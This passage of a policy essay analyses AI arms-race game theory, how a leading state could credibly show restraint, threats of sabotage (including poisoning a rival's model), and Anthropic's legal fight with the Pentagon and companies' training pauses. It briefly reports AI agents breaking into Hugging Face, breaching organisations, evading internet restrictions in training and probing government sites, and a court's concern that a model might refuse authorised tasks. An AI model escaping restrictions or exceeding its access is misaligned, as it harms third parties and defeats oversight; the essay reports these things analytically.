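The payoffs would also change for a targeting model, which poses little risk of shared catastrophe. Lowering that risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains from pausing in Gan's game. If the catastrophe probabilities were zero and everything else stayed the same, the critical window would rise from 6.89 months to about 54. With a prize as large as strategic control of the world, the temptation to break the pause would then be far too strong for any monitoring the two countries would pay for.

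Few military uses of AI offer as much as strategic control, which Gan values at 4. Without the risk of catastrophe, a country in this game gains from breaking the limit only if sole possession of the capability is worth more than 1.2. Below that, both countries hold back even without monitoring. Nuclear weapons in orbit, which both superpowers could do without, were probably worth less than that. Drones that can find their targets after losing contact with their operators are probably worth much more to any army at war.

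## Can the leading state make its restraint believable?

If the United States were about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI, China would have to choose between trusting an American promise not to exploit that lead and attacking before the United States gained it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. Both sides would nearly always prefer some settlement to war, but rational states may fail to reach one because they conceal their strength and resolve, or because they cannot commit to keeping it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this inability to commit causes wars when power shifts greatly in a short time.

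Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, all future years together are worth 20 today. If they fight, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and taking everything, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of the value. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 to each, while sharing equally in peace is worth 10.

Now suppose that from next year one state, the leader, would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. It could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of each year's value from fighting, so it would not settle for less. Its rival can count on at most everything this year and 0.28 of the value in each later year. That is worth 6.3 in total, less than the 8 it can expect from fighting now. The leader would be willing to promise an equal split to avoid this war, but both states know that it would break the promise next year.

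| Value that war destroys | Leader's future chance of winning | Rival's payoff from fighting now | Most the rival can expect from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 70% next year | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| A fifth | 90% next year | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| A fifth | 90%, in four equal yearly steps | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Half | 100% next year | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| Half now, nothing once the leader is ahead | 100% next year | 5.0 | 1.0 |

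A gradual shift is safer because the leader has several years to compensate its rival. The prospect of a very destructive war also protects the weaker state, since even a leader sure of winning would accept half of everything rather than fight a war that would leave little worth having. That protection disappears in the last row, where the leader can win without suffering damage.

Better information would not solve this problem. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and that this certainty made Britain more willing to fight.

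### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The last row describes what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think superintelligence could provide one. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons so fast that it could escape even nuclear retaliation. They expect the lead to come from what they call recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close.

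*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is more doubtful. The leader would need many difficult technologies to work at once to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear. For example, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through. Patell and Guest cite several works that stress these obstacles, including *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). RAND has also argued that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption AI causes.

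The sceptics have the stronger argument about nuclear retaliation, because the leader could lose several cities after a single failure. Hendrycks and Khoja support their view of recursion partly with statements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose companies benefit when people believe in it. But a rival would act on its fears, and it might well fear an advantage that turned out to be impossible.

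### Restraint in using a lead

A state can show restraint by not acquiring a capability, or by acquiring it and not using it against others. Patell and Guest study the second kind, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made it easy to do so.

Restraint in use requires the leader to give up much less than a halt would, because the leader keeps the medical and economic benefits of AI. But a rival can observe less of it. In 1991 George H. W. Bush could show restraint by removing warheads from ships, whereas a government that promises to use its AI peacefully has no equivalent equipment to remove.

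Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. One is that the gains from breaking the promise may far exceed any penalty the leader can agree to today. A $100 billion penalty seems enormous now, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

A government's aims may also change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that fully trusts the leader's present aims will still attack if the chance that they turn aggressive exceeds its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 20 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of a change each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the fifth year.

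### Signals that cost something

Governments can try to support their promises with actions that would hurt a dishonest state. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification of four kinds of cost. In one illustration of their model, the leading state would lose 2 in a preventive war. An aggressive government would gain 10 by dominating its rivals, and a restrained one would gain nothing from doing so.

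**Tying hands** means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise. A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty when using AI, and developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The pledge would restrain an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it were at least 10. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and other countries might be too weak to do so.

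Congress could make a first strike harder by requiring the president to consult it beforehand, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over within hours, so similar wording might not cover it. Presidents can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress.

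**Sunk costs** are payments that a state makes at the start and cannot recover. For example, the United States might spend heavily on research into making AI follow its specification. An aggressive government would pay up to 12 to avoid a preventive war, since it would then gain 10 instead of losing 2. A restrained government would pay no more than 2, so any amount large enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one first. Developers also want obedient models for their own reasons, so this spending would be weak evidence of a government's intentions.

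**Instalment costs** fall due later, whatever the state does. They might include yearly funding for the same research or for audits of the government's own AI systems. An aggressive government would keep paying until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so instalments fail for the same reason as sunk costs.

**Reducible costs** are costs that a state bears up front and recovers by behaving well. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia would work in much the same way. Losing the chips would hurt even a state that no longer cared about its reputation.

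The chips would still have to be worth at least 10 to an aggressive government. That government might also take them back by force, unless the host destroyed them as soon as it noticed the attack. Money would be even less reliable because AI could make it plentiful. Patell and Guest make the only partly practical suggestion that prized historical artefacts would keep their value better.

A promise of restraint is easier to believe when a state would gain less by breaking it. If a government gained only 1 by breaking a promise about drone swarms, a reputational loss of 1 would be enough to make it keep the promise. Pledges that could not restrain a state on the verge of dominance may therefore work for much of ordinary military AI, provided that someone would notice a violation.

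### Removing the option

The leading state could instead try to make an attack impossible, an approach Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that cannot design new superweapons, or AI that refuses to design them even if the president orders it to.

Nobody knows how to build such AI reliably. Users still get models to do things their developers forbid, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. A model that only helped with general science could still produce discoveries useful for weapons, or help build a successor without the guarantee. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret model existed elsewhere.

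Weapons could have similar locks. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Its owner would want to be able to fake an attack to unlock it, and its enemy would want to hide a real attack to keep it locked. A geographical limit would be simpler. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But that missile would also be useless for retaliation, its main purpose, unless something unlocked it after an attack.

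Another idea is to cut power to American military data centres automatically if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Few governments would let a sensor disable their armed forces, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today.

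### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

The United States may not need to reassure a rival completely. The rival might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would want to use one to dominate others. Patell and Guest argue that each doubt reduces how much reassurance the United States must provide.

In the earlier example, the rival attacks if the chance of domination exceeds 20 per cent. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, American signals must convince it that the chance of aggressive use is at most 20 per cent. If it instead thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it in that case, it would not attack even if it put the chance of aggressive use at just under 80 per cent. The reassurance may also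 need to last only until the rival catches up.

This is the most encouraging part of the argument, but the doubts could fade as AI improves, so reassurance might become harder when it matters most. Some signals could also cause alarm. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules on secret AI weapons, a rival might conclude that it had such weapons. Regular talks are less likely to cause alarm. Words alone prove little, but each meeting gives a rival new evidence about the leading state's aims, which may have changed since the last meeting.

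### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect promises to fail, so their proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on threats. Hendrycks and Khoja set out its reasoning:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them as well.
2. Rivals will not trust assurances of peaceful intent.
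3. They can sabotage the projects, because the data centres are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have weak security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
4. The prospect of sabotage should therefore discourage any state from making a bid for dominance.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating measures a state might take against a rival's AI project. The state might begin with cyberattacks, then corrupt ("poison") the rival's model, and in an extreme case destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas these measures are meant to stop a project before it succeeds. They can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

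The threat depends on noticing the project in time. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in 2025. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, and spying meant to monitor a laboratory may look like an attempt to steal its work.

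Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They add that most projections put months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. The first answer misses part of the objection, because a false alarm does more damage when the planned response is an attack. Suppose a rival bids for dominance in one year out of twenty, and intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of the bids but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the harmless years. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

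Sabotage could also escalate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor, and compare sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China or the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

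Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose no more by being sabotaged than by halting its project, so it might as well continue. This is persuasive for a cyberattack that ruins one training run, but less so for a missile strike, because a state that halted would keep its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined state would have to divert money from research to protection.

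Critics also object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, contrasts this with the clear red line of a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line and argue that some vagueness is acceptable. They note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. But AI may take over research gradually inside a laboratory, which would be less obvious than a blackout, and governments could disagree for months about whether a rival had crossed the line.

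Arnold's remaining objection is that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, often at several sites, with more in Europe. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that leading projects still need very large data centres, which would take time and money to protect. That is a good answer for now, but it will weaken if developers learn to train such models on smaller clusters.

### Keeping capabilities in balance

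States could also try to prevent a large lead. If two rivals advanced together, neither would expect a sudden loss of power, so neither would have this reason to attack. The leader would have to wait, share technology or accept limits on its most threatening systems. The United States is doing nearly the opposite with its export controls.

| Approach | Does the leader get the capability? | What the rival relies on | Main weakness |
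|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint in use | Yes | The leader's future intentions | Power may change those intentions |
| Balance of capability | Only alongside its rival | Roughly equal progress | The leader gives up its advantage |
| Threatened sabotage | Not if the threat works | Its own spies and weapons | False alarms and escalation |

A balance fits Powell's analysis best because it limits the shift in power itself. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states close together in a race cut safety drastically, so a balance would also need some limit on speed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will eventually lead to transparency and inspections that both sides accept. That might happen, but sabotage could also destroy the trust that inspectors need.

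Other analysts propose making it less frightening to fall behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience, so that a country could survive a rival's lead without racing or attacking. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Better cyber defences and a secure nuclear deterrent would be useful whatever a rival intended, and they do not require anyone to believe a promise. They would not be enough if superintelligence could defeat every defence.

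### How likely is a preventive attack?

Analysts disagree widely about the risk of preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end and a 2025 article by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. The article's title says that AI could cause the next big war in six ways but "probably won't". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence would threaten stability even more than the nuclear race did.

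The last of these claims could be true even if the risk is low, since a race could make war more likely without making it probable. Earlier weapons also give some reason for scepticism. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

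A preventive war over AI would make sense to a nuclear power's leaders only if they believed that a decisive advantage was possible and close, that the other side would abuse it, and that an attack would stop it without unacceptable losses. They would probably find at least one of these hard to believe. Covert sabotage is more likely, because a government could try it on much weaker evidence and deny responsibility if it failed.

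## Who must hold back when companies build the capability?

A president who promised to hold back on military AI would be making a promise about work that mostly happens outside the government. Companies train general-purpose models and sell them to banks, hospitals and armed forces. An agreement that stopped defence ministries from training large models would have little effect on the American armed forces, because they buy the ones they use.

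In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, and described its approach as "commercial-first". The companies raise far more elsewhere. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A cap on military spending would therefore barely slow the growth of its models.

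### From commercial model to military operations

The national security use of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued the government in 2026. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

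By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude to support the bombing of Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The report said Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using such tools and said humans made the final decisions.

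A limit on defence ministries could have covered the last steps, such as connecting Claude to military data and planning software. But by then Anthropic had already built most of the capability, and would have built it for its commercial customers anyway.

### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a copy that the Pentagon is running. Its limits on military use were therefore only terms in a contract, and they were fairly permissive. By January 2026 they allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake.

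In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop those too. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, labelling it a danger to national security, or treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

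Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a competitor.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under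 FASCSA* explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

The appeals court did not think Anthropic had bad motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had found that incident less telling because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

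The appeals ruling complicates Patell and Guest's idea of reassuring rivals with AI that refuses to design superweapons even if the president orders it to. By the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could probably exclude such a model for refusing. The ruling may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

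So far, a developer can refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from getting similar technology from a competitor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a court brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, but they signed it in a personal capacity. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder to work around, though the government might then carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

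A better model gives a developer some bargaining power. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the company was still withholding from the public. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Delaying a public release can therefore leave an intelligence agency among a model's few users.

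### What the companies' pauses show

Companies can also hold back from building models, whoever the customer is. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

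Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless halted some of their work later that year. OpenAI describes its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company and date announced | What stopped | What happened beforehand | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for release | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
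| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions during training | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks |

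News agencies disagree about why OpenAI paused in September. The Press Trust of India reported that it paused because the agent got around the restrictions, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

The first three pauses followed accidents that embarrassed the company responsible. A developer whose agents attack strangers has reason to stop even if its competitors don't. A state would have a similar reason to pause a system it might lose control of, but much less reason to pause a targeting model.

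Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint under competition. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). There is no sign that Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, also slowed down.

The delay was also narrower than the headlines implied. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects, and Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company also released two new models on 9 November. States that paused one kind of military AI could likewise continue developing all other kinds.

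Anthropic is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making the next one more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research. A state that promised to do only defensive research would likewise decide for itself what counts as defensive.

### The steps that competitors copied

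In September, after the summer's accidents, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing AI progress so that safety work could keep up. "Pacing the Frontier" was also the name of a letter by AI employees. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
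3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November.

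Amodei sees this as part of a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices, partly to attract staff. But competitors copied the use of evaluators and not the six-week delay, which cost much more. Similarly, the arms limits that states accepted most readily were on things of little military value. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi also objects that a company that wants to lead by example must stay near the front of the race, which encourages others to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

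### A government that could bind every company

Congress could require every American developer to slow down at once, so none would fall behind another by obeying. Amodei says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He wants one that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and would let regulators stop unsafe training. States lack this remedy because nobody could impose such a law on both the United States and China.

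American companies need their government's help to reach some agreements that states could reach by themselves. Amodei writes that certain kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging", probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. The White House could help, but Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown.

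The government is also poorly placed to regulate military AI because it is a customer. It punished Anthropic for refusing two military and surveillance uses, so it seems unlikely to support a law restricting its own use of AI. Congress could slow down every company and still exempt the armed forces, much as the European Union exempted military uses from its AI Act. A pause in training would leave the Pentagon free to find new uses for the models it already has.

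### Could a rival tell that a company had paused?

A Chinese official who wanted to check Anthropic's delay would have little evidence. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the training start. The best public evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold its shares. In it, the company told investors that it had chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. But the prospectus cannot show whether Anthropic has kept to the delay since.

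The new evaluators could confirm when training starts, but the Chinese official would have to trust people chosen by an American company. The evaluators could not report how the Pentagon uses Claude, because Anthropic does not know. Satellites would not help much, because they cannot show whether a data centre is training a model.

Even a confirmed delay might not reassure China. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by one company would still leave China behind unless the lead is already shorter than that.

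An American official would find it at least as hard to check a pause in China. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so a long gap between releases would be noticeable. But a developer could keep training and hold back the results, or give them only to the army. The lawsuits over Claude put details of the Pentagon's AI use on the public record, but the official could hardly count on a similar dispute becoming public in China.

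If the two governments used their incident channel to announce large training runs, each would have to trust the other to report its companies' plans honestly, even for models that the other's armed forces were waiting to use.
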